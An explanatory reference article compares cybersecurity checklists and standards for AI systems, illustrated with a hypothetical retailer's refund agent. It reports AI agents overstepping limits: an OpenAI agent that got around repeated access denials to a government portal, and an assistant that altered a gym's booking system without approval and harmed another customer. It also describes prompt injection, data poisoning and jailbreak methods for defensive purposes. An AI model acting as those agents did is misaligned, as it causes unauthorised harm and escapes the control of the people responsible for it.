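# Minimum-practice cybersecurity checklists for AI systems

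## Minimum-practice checklists and how AI systems can be attacked

A minimum-practice checklist is a short list of security measures that a government agency or standards body expects every organisation in scope to have in place. The best-known example for ordinary IT is the Essential Eight, which the Australian Signals Directorate (2017), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, designed for internet-connected networks, including their laptops, servers, email, browsers and user accounts. AI systems run on such networks, so the same measures protect the machines they run on. But AI systems also have parts that ordinary software lacks, and several attacks on those parts involve no unpatched software, stolen password or malicious program. A minimum checklist for AI would have to cover both the underlying machines and these additional parts.

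### The Essential Eight

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model* (2017) gives detailed requirements for each measure. In brief:

- Patch applications: install security fixes promptly, within 48 hours for an online service if the vendor rates the flaw critical or a working exploit exists.
- Patch operating systems: do the same for the systems underneath, and replace versions that the vendor no longer supports.
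- Multi-factor authentication: require something the user has, such as a security key, as well as a password.
- Restrict administrative privileges: give powerful accounts only to people whose duties need them, and keep those accounts away from email and the web.
- Application control: let only approved programs run.
- Restrict Microsoft Office macros: block the small programs embedded in Office documents, above all in files from the internet.
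- User application hardening: switch off risky features in browsers and other everyday software.
- Regular backups: keep copies of data, applications and settings, and practise restoring them.

Organisations place themselves on a scale from Maturity Level Zero to Maturity Level Three. Level Zero means that there are weaknesses which even an unambitious attacker could exploit. The agency ties the other levels to the attackers they are meant to stop. At Level One these are people with widely available tools who will take any victim they can find. Level Two assumes someone willing to spend more time on a target, for example on convincing phishing emails that get around weak multi-factor authentication. Level Three assumes an adaptive attacker who relies much less on public tools and may steal the token that proves a user has logged in. The Australian Signals Directorate concedes that Level Three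 will not stop an attacker with enough time, money and patience. It also wants organisations to reach the same level on all eight measures before moving up on any of them, since the measures complement each other. (The scale itself has moved around: the agency dropped Level Zero for a while and then brought it back, as iTnews' *ACSC reinstates level zero maturity rating in Essential Eight* reported.)

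The eight grew out of a list of 35 mitigation strategies that the agency drew up after studying intrusions into government networks. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Top four mitigation strategies to protect your ICT system* (2012) dates the list to 2009, while *Cyber Attacks*, a report by the national auditor, ANAO, dates it to 2010. The 2012 paper recommended that senior managers begin with four strategies: application whitelisting (the older name for application control), patching applications, patching operating systems, and minimising administrative privileges. The government made this Top Four mandatory for its agencies in 2013.

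In 2017 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) expanded its four recommended strategies to eight and widened their aim beyond targeted intrusions, as iTnews reported in *Overhaul of ASD's Top 4 cyber threat strategies*. According to the agency's *Strategies to mitigate cybersecurity incidents*, it added multi-factor authentication because password theft and abuse of remote access had become common, and made macro settings a separate measure because malicious macros had become common too. Backups are included mostly because of ransomware.

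### Why a short list

The agency also maintains a full catalogue, the Information Security Manual, with hundreds of controls (a control is a single security measure, technical or organisational). The argument for singling out four or eight was mainly that most organisations have limited money and staff. The Cyber Security Operations Centre's *Strategies to Mitigate Targeted Cyber Intrusions* (2014) made this point and described the Top Four as the "sweet spot" where a fairly small investment bought a large gain. The SANS Institute, an American security training organisation, had already given the Australians an award for this approach. Its announcement, *Australian Defence Signals Directorate Wins U.S. National Cybersecurity Innovation Award* (2011), said that executives who asked how much security was enough usually got "thick books of ill-defined controls" that they could not afford to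 implement.

The Australian Signals Directorate said that at least 85% of the intrusions it responded to in 2011 used unsophisticated techniques, which the Top Four would have mitigated if the victims had implemented them as a package. This figure is the agency's judgement about its own caseload, not the result of a trial. *Raising the Bar for Cybersecurity* (Lewis, 2013) turned it into a much bolder claim, that organisations which adopted the four measures saw their risk fall by 85%.

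The Australian Signals Directorate rates 37 strategies for effectiveness, from "essential" down to "limited", and separately for cost and likely user resistance. The Essential Eight are those rated "essential", even though five of them have a high upfront cost. Continuous intrusion detection is rated one step lower for effectiveness, has a "very high" cost, and is not among the eight. An organisation can therefore meet every Level One requirement without anyone monitoring its logs.

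With a full framework, an organisation starts from its own assets and risks and selects controls from a large catalogue to match. A checklist skips that analysis and gives everyone the same items, which makes them quick to explain and check but means that none reflect what is peculiar to one organisation. The two can be used together. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Essential Eight maturity model and ISM mapping* links each Essential Eight requirement to a control in the Information Security Manual, and the agency tells organisations to add further controls where their circumstances call for it. Lewis similarly urged the White House to have agencies adopt the few measures immediately while NIST, the US standards institute, wrote its comprehensive set. Even a short list can be hard to complete. Only 22% of Australian federal entities reached Level Two overall in 2025, according to IDM's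 *ASD Flags Next Generation of Essential Eight* (2026).

### "An Essential Eight for AI"

The phrase "an Essential Eight for AI" refers to the idea of a similarly short list for AI systems, but no official list appears to have that title as of December 2026. The closest name is the "Essential Ten", which the cyber strategist Ghaith Kayed proposed in IDM's *Rethinking the Essential Eight* to start a discussion. Kayed would keep the original eight and add AI system integrity, which includes testing models against hostile inputs, and data provenance, the record of where training data came from and how it has changed. The Australian Government's *Guidance for AI adoption* lists six "essential practices" for AI, but they deal with governance, risk management and human oversight more than with security.

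The manual published by the agency behind the Essential Eight contains AI-specific controls, some of them new in June 2026, as IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence* describes. That same month, one of the agency's officials, Chris Horlyck, raised the possibility of a separate chapter on AI agents in the framework that will replace the Essential Eight. His reasons, given in iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*, were that software agents need their own rules on identity and access, and that prompt injection (explained below) is too different from what conventional controls deal with.

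### What an AI system adds

A hypothetical retailer has a support agent that handles 20,000 conversations a day. The retailer built it on an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. As an AI agent, it takes actions through software tools with limited human involvement. It reads customer emails and help pages, looks up orders, and can issue refunds of up to $200. The Essential Eight would do a lot to protect the servers it runs on. Application control, for instance, would block an unapproved program that arrived as an email attachment, but it would not stop an email whose wording gets the model to issue a refund, because no unapproved program runs in that case.

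The core of the agent is its weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. They are stored in a very large file, and nobody can tell what the model will do by reading that file, the way a programmer could with source code. The training data consists of whatever the original developer used, plus the past support conversations the retailer used to train the model further (fine-tuning). At run time the model works from a prompt, which includes the customer's message and a system prompt containing the retailer's standing instructions on tone, rules and refund policy. The software also fetches help pages and order records and adds them to the prompt as retrieved text. The agent also has tools, such as a refund function. Any web shop has one, but here the text the model generates determines when it runs.

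ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the European standard EN 304 223, treats AI separately because of much the same differences, citing risks such as data poisoning and indirect prompt injection. It distinguishes the developer, who creates or adapts a model or system, from the system operator, who deploys and runs it. The retailer is both, so it has to consider attacks on the model's development as well as on its use.

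### The basic attacks

An attacker who can alter a model file on its way from the publisher to the retailer can hide ordinary malware in it, because some file formats can carry code that runs as soon as someone loads the model. The attacker can also change the weights so that the model behaves normally until a chosen phrase appears in its input. A malware scanner may well find hidden code, but it is unlikely to detect altered weights, which are just numbers among billions of others. ETSI requires developers to release cryptographic hashes for the model components they share. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the hash. If the file's hash matches one from a trusted source, the retailer knows it has the file the publisher released, but not whether that file was safe when published.

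Data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data to change how the model behaves. According to guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with agencies from ten other countries, attackers can add new data, modify existing data, poison a source before the developer collects from it, or supply false feedback. Suppose the retailer retrains its model every month on conversations that customers rated highly. Without breaking into any system, someone with a few hundred accounts could file plausible refund claims that all contain the same odd phrase, give each successful one five stars, and wait for the model to associate the phrase with paying out. ETSI warns that poisoned data is likely to be discovered only after training, if at all. There would be no faulty line of code to fix, so the retailer would have to find the bad examples and retrain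 without them, or go back to an earlier model.

An attacker can steal a model simply by copying its weights, since whoever has them has the model. An attacker can also do it without a break-in, by sending the model a great many questions and using the answers to build an approximate replica. In the Australian Signals Directorate's example, a competitor queries an insurer's pricing model until it can imitate the quotes. Limiting how fast outsiders can query a model slows this down. The retailer's original model is public, so only the fine-tuned version is worth stealing. However, attackers can download the public model and rehearse attacks on it in private.

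Attackers can extract training data because models memorise some of it. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a case from November 2023, when researchers reported that asking ChatGPT to repeat a word forever made it reproduce training data, including personal information, at a much higher rate than normal. Subtler attacks include model inversion, in which an attacker infers sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs, and membership inference, in which the attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training set. If the retailer fine-tuned on raw customer emails, its agent might give one customer another's address. Access rules on the order database would not prevent that, because the address is in the model's weights, which have no per-customer permissions.

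Other attacks work through the input while the model is running. An adversarial example is an input crafted to produce a wrong answer. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the hypothetical example of a user who speeds up a song slightly so that a copyright checker misses it but listeners still recognise it.

In a prompt injection attack, the attacker puts instructions in text that the model reads, so that the model will follow them. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation, often as a jailbreak, which is an attempt to get the model to drop its safety restrictions. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves them in an email, web page or document that the model will later read. Suppose a customer emails a retailer to complain about a late parcel and adds, in white type on a white background, that company policy now grants a $200 refund to everyone who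 complains. The retailer's software combines the system prompt, a help page and the email into one sequence of text and passes it to the model. The model generates a continuation, which may be a call to the refund tool. The refund code then pays, because the request is valid and comes from an authorised agent. If this worked in one conversation in a thousand, a retailer with 20,000 conversations a day would lose $4,000 a day.

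No simple patch exists for this, because it isn't caused by a specific mistake in the code. In SQL injection, a much older attack, someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent it because databases can take the command and the user's text separately and never run the text as a command. A language model, however, receives instructions and data in the same stream of tokens (words and fragments of words), and only its training helps it tell them apart. Developers can mark where the customer's text begins and train the model to ignore orders after that point. This helps, but the marker is itself part of the stream, and training makes the model less likely to obey an attacker but doesn't rule it out. Filters for known attack phrases are also fallible, since attackers can always reword. One early jailbreak told ChatGPT to play a character called DAN, for "Do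 Anything Now", and the Australian Signals Directorate notes that new versions of the prompt got past OpenAI's fixes several times.

The retailer can still limit the effects of a successful injection. If ordinary code enforces the $200 ceiling on refunds, the ceiling holds regardless of the model's input.

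## Which checklists for AI exist, and which practices they share

Several government agencies and standards bodies have published lists of security measures for AI systems, most of them much longer than eight items. An organisation that wants a single list should probably start with ETSI's EN 304 223, because it separates requirements from recommendations and assigns duties to particular parties. A small organisation may find it easier to start with Canada's ten actions. Anyone who runs an AI agent will also want the guidance on agents from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). All of these are voluntary, but the EU makes some of the same practices compulsory for certain systems and models, and Australia plans to do so for the companies that develop the most advanced models.

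### EN 304 223

The standard is based on the Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, a voluntary code that the UK government published in January 2025. ETSI issued its version as a technical specification, TS 104 223, in April 2025 and adopted it as a European Standard on 8 December 2025. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and to withdraw any conflicting national standards. It applies to AI models and systems in general, but ETSI did not design it for academics who build systems only for research and will never deploy them.

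ETSI groups the 13 principles into five phases of a system's life. The principles contain 72 numbered provisions (51 main provisions and 21 sub-provisions). Of these, 49 contain "shall", which marks a requirement, and the other 23 contain only "should", which marks a recommendation. An organisation that claims to conform must meet every requirement that applies to it, but it can depart from a recommendation.

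| Phase | Principles | Provisions with "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 22 | 9 |
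| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with end-users and affected entities | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates, patches and mitigations; 12. Monitor behaviour | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |

Forty of ETSI's 49 requirements belong to design and development. Some of these, such as maintaining an incident plan, continue after launch, but few requirements deal specifically with a running system. Operators must log system and user actions, but ETSI only recommends analysing the logs, using independent security testers and repeating security tests after a major update. In principle, an organisation could conform without anyone checking what its agent had done. Level One of the Essential Eight has much the same gap. ETSI is strictest on the supply chain, where all six provisions are requirements.

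Besides developers and system operators, ETSI defines three groups. Data custodians control who may use the data and keep it intact. End-users are the staff and customers who use the system, and affected entities are people and technologies that the system may affect even if they never interact with it. ETSI names the parties primarily responsible for 12 of the 13 principles. Developers appear in all 12, operators in all but documentation, and data custodians in three (awareness, assets and the supply chain). ETSI names nobody for Principle 10, but most of its provisions fall on operators.

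### What falls on the retailer

The retailer with the support agent is a developer, a system operator and a data custodian. It is a data custodian because it controls the order records and customer emails. It would count as a developer even without fine-tuning the model, because it wrote the system prompt and connected the model to the refund tool. Fine-tuning adds further duties.

As operator, the retailer must:

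- test the agent before it goes live, and log what the system and its users do afterwards;
- tell customers how it uses and stores their data, including whether their conversations go into retraining, and warn them before it updates the model;
- adapt its disaster recovery plans to attacks aimed at AI systems;
- justify its choice in writing if the downloaded model is poorly documented or poorly secured, and share that document with end-users.

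Many duties apply to both developers and operators, so the retailer would have them whichever role it emphasized. It must keep an inventory of its assets and how they connect, and give the agent only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. It must publish a policy on how outsiders can report vulnerabilities. It must also write, test and maintain incident and recovery plans, and rerun evaluations on the model it downloaded instead of relying on the publisher's results.

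As the developer of the agent, the retailer has to keep an audit trail covering its models, datasets and prompts. It also has to manage the risk from functions it doesn't need. For example, if the downloaded model can read images but the agent only needs to read text, image input gives attackers one more place to hide instructions.

If the retailer fine-tunes the model, the duties on training data and weights also apply. It needs a separate environment for tuning. Because its customer conversations are not public, any used as training data may be kept only in the training and development environments. The retailer has to check and clean that data, and do so again whenever it revises the model in response to user feedback. That would include every monthly retraining on highly rated conversations, which the poisoning attack exploits through fake five-star ratings. The retailer must also protect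 the tuned weights proportionately if they could be confidential. They could well be, since they may have memorised customers' addresses. The duty to release hashes applies only if the retailer passes model components to someone else.

ETSI acknowledges that some of the developer provisions apply less to systems that involve open-source models. This probably means more work for the retailer. It has no contract with the publisher of a model it downloaded for free, so it can't count on anyone to notify it of a flaw or supply a fix. A competitor that rented a model from a vendor could require both in its contract.

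### Lists for agents, small organisations and cloud services

EN 304 223 contains little that is specific to agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is a better source of practices for them. The agency wrote this non-binding guidance with five partner agencies from the other Five Eyes countries and published it in May 2026 for government, critical infrastructure and industry. It recommends 108 practices across four stages: 14 for designing agents, 34 for developing them, 23 for deploying them and 37 for operating them. About a third of the practices concern a running system, while eight of ETSI's 72 provisions cover the maintenance phase. The guidance lists another 14 practices, on future risks, for security practitioners and researchers who want to help develop better standards.

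The agencies indicate which parts of the guidance are most relevant to developers, vendors or operators, but they don't rank the practices or use a word like ETSI's "shall" to mark any as mandatory. All 108 together would make a poor minimum because they range from limiting an agent's privileges, which every organisation should do, to making an agent prove cryptographically that it is running unmodified code, which few retailers could do.

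Appendix A comes much closer to a minimum. It contains 18 prerequisites for organisations to consider before they introduce agents, ten for design and eight for development. Most are ordinary security practices that an organisation needs before it gives an agent access to, for example, its payment system: strong authentication, least privilege, credentials that expire when a job is complete, risk management for third-party software, threat modelling, and regular tests of the incident response plan.

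One of the guidance's hypothetical scenarios is close to the retailer's situation. An organisation sets up an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up account information. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing what it can access, and the system checks permissions only at startup. An attacker who compromises the component can use the agent to call sensitive account functions, because the agent still relies on the old permission decisions. The attacker then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The attack doesn't require prompt injection, and the $200 ceiling might not help if those other agents have separate ceilings or none.

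The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. If a retailer uses an agent to issue refunds, a single $200 refund is a small loss, but the retailer would lose $4 million if all 20,000 conversations in a day ended in one. It would therefore also need to limit the daily total before it could call the task low-risk.

Small organisations have a shorter option in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Top 10 artificial intelligence security actions*. The Centre recommends these voluntary actions to organisations of all sizes and sectors, as a supplement to its existing list for ordinary IT. Two of the ten, on deepfakes and on AI-powered cyberattacks, are about attackers who use AI, and would be relevant even to a business with no AI system. The list is longer than its title suggests, with more than 70 bullet points under the ten headings. Some are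 too demanding for a small organisation, and the advice to be able to operate in isolation for up to three months is meant for critical infrastructure. Still, the headings make a workable agenda, and the Centre sometimes suggests an easier first step. For example, it recommends signing models and code cryptographically, but accepts checking hashes "as a start".

Singapore has three voluntary documents for system owners. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Securing Agentic AI* (2026), the *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* contain the basic principles, while a *Companion Guide* offers practical controls that owners "may consider". The agency published both in October 2024, and they cover a system's life from planning to disposal, according to its *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). An addendum on agents followed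 in June 2026. Owners use it to map an agent's workflow, find the points where an attacker could get in, and then choose suitable controls. Its worked examples, which include coding assistants, client onboarding and fraud detection, make it a good choice for someone who understands the principles but isn't sure how to apply them.

The longest list is the *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that shares the abbreviation CSA with the Singaporean agency. It extends the Alliance's earlier matrix for cloud services to cloud-based AI, and originally had 243 control objectives in 18 domains. Version 1.1 increased this to 247 and added material for assessments and audits (Virtualization Review, *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework*, 2026). The matrix is for providers, customers and others in the AI supply chain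 who need to assess or audit controls in detail. No law requires it, although a customer could require it in a contract. It is a full catalogue rather than a minimum, and a small retailer would find it more useful as a source of questions for vendors than as a plan for its own work.

### Eight recurring practices

The same practices recur across these lists. The table groups them under eight headings created for this reference. In ETSI's column, "required" means that at least one "shall" provision covers the practice. The other two columns contain only recommendations.

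| Practice | ETSI, EN 304 223 | Australian Signals Directorate and partners, on agents | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, ten actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Required | Yes: registries of agents and third-party components | Yes: an AI bill of materials, which lists models, datasets and software |
| Provenance checks | Required: records of public training data, hashes for shared components | Yes: confirm that components come from trusted sources | Yes: track where data came from, sign or hash models |
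| Least privilege | Required | Yes, with short-lived credentials | Yes: role-based limits on high-risk tools and agents |
| Protection of models and data | Required | Partly: data loss prevention and encryption, little on model theft | Yes, including a watch for mass queries that could copy a model |
| Human approval of high-impact actions | Partly: means of oversight recommended, no approval step | Yes | Yes, with emergency shutdown |
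| Adversarial testing | Partly: security testing required, no particular attacks specified | Yes | Yes |
| Logging and monitoring | Logging required, analysis recommended | Yes | Yes |
| Incident response with recovery | Required | Yes, with a way to roll back to a known good version | Yes, with practice exercises |

The lists differ most on human approval. Under EN 304 223, developers and operators who rely on human oversight to reduce a risk must support it with technical measures, but they don't have to require human approval for anything. The Five Eyes agencies recommend that agents get human approval before any high-impact action, and that designers or operators, rather than the agent, decide which actions need it. This is probably because ETSI wrote for AI systems in general, many of which only produce text or predictions for a person to read.

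The table omits Singapore's documents and the AI Controls Matrix because users select controls from them, so an entry would not show that the publisher expected everyone to adopt that control. The matrix does cover many of the same practices. Open Security Architecture's *CSA AI Controls Matrix v1.0.3* links the matrix's objectives to US government controls on access, audit records, supply-chain risk, incident response and contingency planning, among others. The table also omits NIST's AI profile and control overlays because they extend general frameworks, and the SL5 standard because it concerns frontier models that need protection from the most capable state attackers.

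The eight headings also leave out some measures that are on the lists. The most obvious is staff training, to which ETSI devotes its whole first principle. Others are patching, filters on model inputs and outputs, contracts with vendors, vulnerability disclosure policies, notices to customers, and the secure deletion of old models and data. EN 304 223 requires several of these, so a retailer with all eight practices in place would not conform if it gave its staff no AI security training.

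### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes several of the eight practices compulsory, but only for certain systems and models. Providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores people for credit, must build in automatic logging and a means of human oversight. They must also protect the systems against attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, must assign people to oversee them and keep any logs they control for at least six months. Most of these duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, so organisations with high-risk systems need to check which date now applies.

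The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable models. These providers must carry out adversarial testing, track and report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on.

The Act's roles don't exactly match those in EN 304 223. ETSI notes that a developer can be a provider under the Act, and an operator can be a deployer but can also become a provider by changing the system. The retailer might therefore be both a deployer and a provider. This matters less because an ordinary customer support agent is not among the Act's high-risk uses. The retailer's main duty under the Act would be to tell customers they are dealing with an AI, which is not a security measure.

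Following EN 304 223 does not create a legal presumption of compliance with the Act either. A standard does so only if the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal for that purpose, and ETSI lists the Act only as background reading. The Act is also much less specific than a list of controls. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) compared the Act with the 247 objectives in its own matrix and found no gap for 50, a partial gap for 112 and a full gap for 85. The Alliance considers this normal because regulatory frameworks leave out implementation controls on purpose.

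Australia's plan covers far fewer companies. On 10 November 2026 the government announced that it would legislate mandatory safety and security protections for frontier AI companies operating in the country. The announcement followed an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent broke into a government portal for health statistics. After the portal denied it access several times, the agent found another way in, reached non-public files and was able to write data to an internal server, according to a dpa report in Rhein-Zeitung, *Nach OpenAI-Vorfall*. Investigators have so far found no theft of personal information. OpenAI told the government only in September, by email to a generic inbox that staff check once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026).

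An Australian law firm's summary, Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), lists six proposed duties. Frontier AI companies would have to:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation of those models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
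- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to updated standards and rules as technologies change.

The duties on security controls, evaluation and incidents overlap with the practices in the table, but the announcement is too general to show whether specific practices such as least privilege would be compulsory. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that a new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties" and that the Australian AI Safety Institute would carry out the evaluations. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the incident. One is to consider criminal law reforms, possibly including an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by their models.

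None of this is law yet. The announcement didn't include a draft bill, a start date or a threshold for which companies count as frontier developers, and dpa expects the bill to reach parliament in early 2027. A parliamentary committee has since made 46 recommendations, which don't change the law either. The committee suggests that evaluators work inside the companies with "employee-like access", according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026).

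Most Australian organisations will not be frontier AI companies, so the duties would not apply to them. A retailer that fine-tunes a downloaded model is very unlikely to qualify. The model's publisher might qualify, depending on how the bill defines a frontier AI company and whether an overseas publisher counts as operating in Australia when Australians download its weights.

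## How far general cybersecurity frameworks already cover AI

General cybersecurity frameworks cover most of what surrounds an AI system: the servers, staff accounts, software libraries and incident response plans. They offer much less protection when approved software, properly logged in and acting within its permissions, does something harmful because of text it read. The longer catalogues of controls have started to address this, but the Essential Eight doesn't, so an organisation can meet all eight measures and still have most of the AI-specific work left to do.

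### The Essential Eight, measure by measure

Each of the Essential Eight measures has a reasonable counterpart for an AI system. The counterparts in this table are interpretations, and Essential Eight assessments do not include them.

| Measure | Counterpart for an AI system | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Patch applications | Update the software that runs the model and connects it to tools; change models if the publisher fixes a flaw | No update removes prompt injection, and a new model may behave differently in ways that only testing reveals |
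| Patch operating systems | Do the same for the servers and graphics-card drivers underneath | Has no bearing on how the model responds to text |
| Multi-factor authentication | Require it of staff who can change weights, prompts or tools; give the agent its own identity and short-lived credentials | A valid login shows which agent is calling, but not whose instructions it is following |
| Restrict administrative privileges | Give the agent only the tools and records its task needs | The agent can misuse a permission it does need, such as issuing refunds |
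| Application control | Keep an approved list of tools, connectors and model files | An approved tool can run with harmful inputs |
| Restrict Microsoft Office macros | Stop text from outside from triggering actions | No setting separates instructions from other text |
| User application hardening | Switch off web browsing, image input and other features the agent doesn't need | A support agent has to read what customers write |
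| Regular backups | Save earlier versions of the model, prompts, settings and training data | The earlier version may be poisoned too, and restoring it recovers neither money nor leaked data |

None of the eight measures addresses instructions hidden in text. Office macros look like the best precedent for prompt injection, since in both cases a document from outside carries commands. Office can block a macro and still display the document's text, but an email to the support agent has no separate part to block, because the attacker's instruction is written in ordinary sentences, like a customer's complaint.

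Multi-factor authentication needs the most reinterpretation. In *Updating the Essential Eight for the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), Morey Haber points out that AI agents have no such thing. Haber, an adviser at the security vendor BeyondTrust, would instead document every agent's identity, give it a responsible human owner, and issue credentials that expire quickly and work only for a specific resource or context. Haber considers these measures functionally equivalent to multi-factor authentication, which seems generous. They limit what a thief can do with a stolen credential, but an attacker who uses prompt injection doesn't need to steal one, because the agent is already logged in.

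An approved list of tools has a similar weakness. In another hypothetical scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners, a company uses an agent to install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch everywhere and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because it has write access across the file system. Restricting it to the folders that patches need would have protected the logs. Approving or banning the agent as a whole would not have helped, since the company needed it.

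AI systems can cause harm without an attacker. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a case from August 2026 in which an AI assistant, while carrying out its user's request, changed an Australian gym's booking system without the user's approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this. The Essential Eight's maturity levels, by contrast, describe what it takes to stop increasingly skilled attackers.

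An organisation that meets the Essential Eight as written may have none of the counterparts in the middle column. At Level One, for example, application control covers only workstations, but the retailer's model runs on a server. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for system hardening* (2026) lists AI applications beside browsers and email clients under "user application hardening", which is also the name of one of the eight measures, but it marks its controls for AI applications as not part of the Essential Eight.

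### The manual behind the Essential Eight

Those guidelines are a chapter of the Information Security Manual, which goes much further on AI. In December 2025 the agency added controls for checking the source and integrity of models and training data, and for limiting the rate of queries to a model. In March 2026, according to IDM, it added a principle that boards or executive committees must ensure AI is secure, controllable and supervised by humans. Three months later it told organisations to establish a baseline of how an AI application normally behaves and watch for deviations.

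The Australian Signals Directorate's *September 2026 changes* (2026) introduces 44 new controls, seven of them on AI agents. Under the agent controls, each agent should have its own identity, not shared with staff or other agents. The organisation should keep a register of each agent's owner, purpose, credentials, tools and accessible data. It should also restrict agents to the tools they need and log every tool call, external request and output.

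One control deals directly with hidden instructions. Under it, organisations should treat any outside content an agent retrieves as untrusted data, even after filtering, and mark it off clearly from the system instructions. They should also prevent that content from overriding system instructions, access controls, tool permissions or requirements for human approval.

Ordinary code can enforce much of this, including the refund ceiling and any approval step. The system instructions are harder to protect. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for software development* (2026) says that validation, sanitisation and delimiters reduce the risk of indirect prompt injection but can't be relied on to eliminate it. An assessor could check the tool permissions fairly easily, but would struggle to confirm that the model always follows the system instructions.

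So a general catalogue can cover AI, including the attack that fits conventional controls worst, but its length is a problem. The Essential Eight draws on 126 of the manual's 1,143 controls and on none of September's 44, according to the *Essential Eight replacement tracker* (2026) from Epic IT, an Australian IT services company. (The tracker wrongly describes all 44 as controls on AI agents. Five of them, for example, concern MACsec, a protocol that encrypts network links.) The manual runs to 261 pages, and only Australian government agencies and organisations that process government data have to follow it unless another law or direction applies, according to iTnews' *ASD draws a hard line on developers lacking security skills*. An ordinary retailer could follow the AI controls voluntarily, but only if it knew about them.

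### NIST, ISO, CIS and Cyber Essentials

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework lists 106 outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The outcomes are general enough to apply to AI without rewording. For example, an organisation that manages an inventory of its software can include its models in it. The framework does not explain how an outcome changes when the asset is a model.

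NIST is filling that gap with an AI profile and published a preliminary draft in December 2025. The profile adds considerations to the framework's outcomes in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Someone securing a support agent mainly needs the first area.

The profile describes outcomes, while NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue lists the controls themselves, more than a thousand including enhancements. An overlay selects controls from that catalogue and adapts them to a particular situation. In August 2025 NIST proposed overlays for five AI uses, including single agents, systems of several agents, and AI development. An overlay for single agents would suit the retailer best, because it could specify how the existing control on least privilege applies to a refund tool. NIST was still developing the overlays in early 2026, so anyone citing them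 or the profile in a contract should check which versions are current and whether they are final.

ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are standards for management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews through which an organisation handles a subject. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security and has 93 reference controls. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers AI and has 38, on matters such as the effects of AI on people, data quality and provenance, documentation, event logs and suppliers. The standards share a structure, so a company that has adopted one can extend its existing management system to cover the other.

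ISO/IEC 42001 covers more than security, and its certificate is not a security rating for a model. A retailer with both certificates should have a process that identifies prompt injection as a risk and assigns someone to treat it. But the retailer does its own risk assessment and justifies its own choice of controls, and neither standard contains a specific instruction to cap what an agent can refund. The retailer also defines what each certificate covers, so a customer who relies on one should ask whether the scope includes the agent and request the statement of applicability, which lists the chosen controls.

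The CIS Controls, from the US non-profit Center for Internet Security, are closer to a checklist. They contain 153 safeguards under 18 headings, and CIS recommends a first group of 56 to every organisation. The 56 include inventories of software and data, limits on administrator accounts, collection of audit logs, and a list of service providers. All are useful for AI, but none covers penetration testing or secure application development, so a small company that built its own agent and applied only those 56 would miss the headings that matter most to it as a developer.

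The UK's Cyber Essentials is shorter still, with five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access control and malware protection. It covers cloud services that hold an organisation's data, so staff accounts for a rented AI assistant need multi-factor authentication. This helps because someone who takes over such an account could read its conversations. But the five controls don't cover how the assistant responds to hostile text, so a buyer can learn almost nothing about that from a Cyber Essentials certificate.

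### ASD Essentials

The Australian Signals Directorate published ASD Essentials, the successor to the Essential Eight, on 15 October 2026. Its first three chapters cover enterprise IT, operational technology (the systems that control industrial equipment) and cloud, and none is specifically about AI.

Each chapter uses principles, actions and domains (Information Age, 2026). A principle is an outcome the organisation should achieve. Actions are the steps needed to achieve it, and the agency has mapped many of them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of attack techniques. Domains are groups of business functions and assets with similar risks. In an invented example, a principle might be that only verified users get access, an action might be to require phishing-resistant authentication, and identity services might be one domain where that applies. The enterprise IT chapter has eight domains,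 and an organisation has to assess each action in every relevant domain, according to Epic IT's *The Essential 8 Compliance Guide for Australian Businesses (2026)* (2026).

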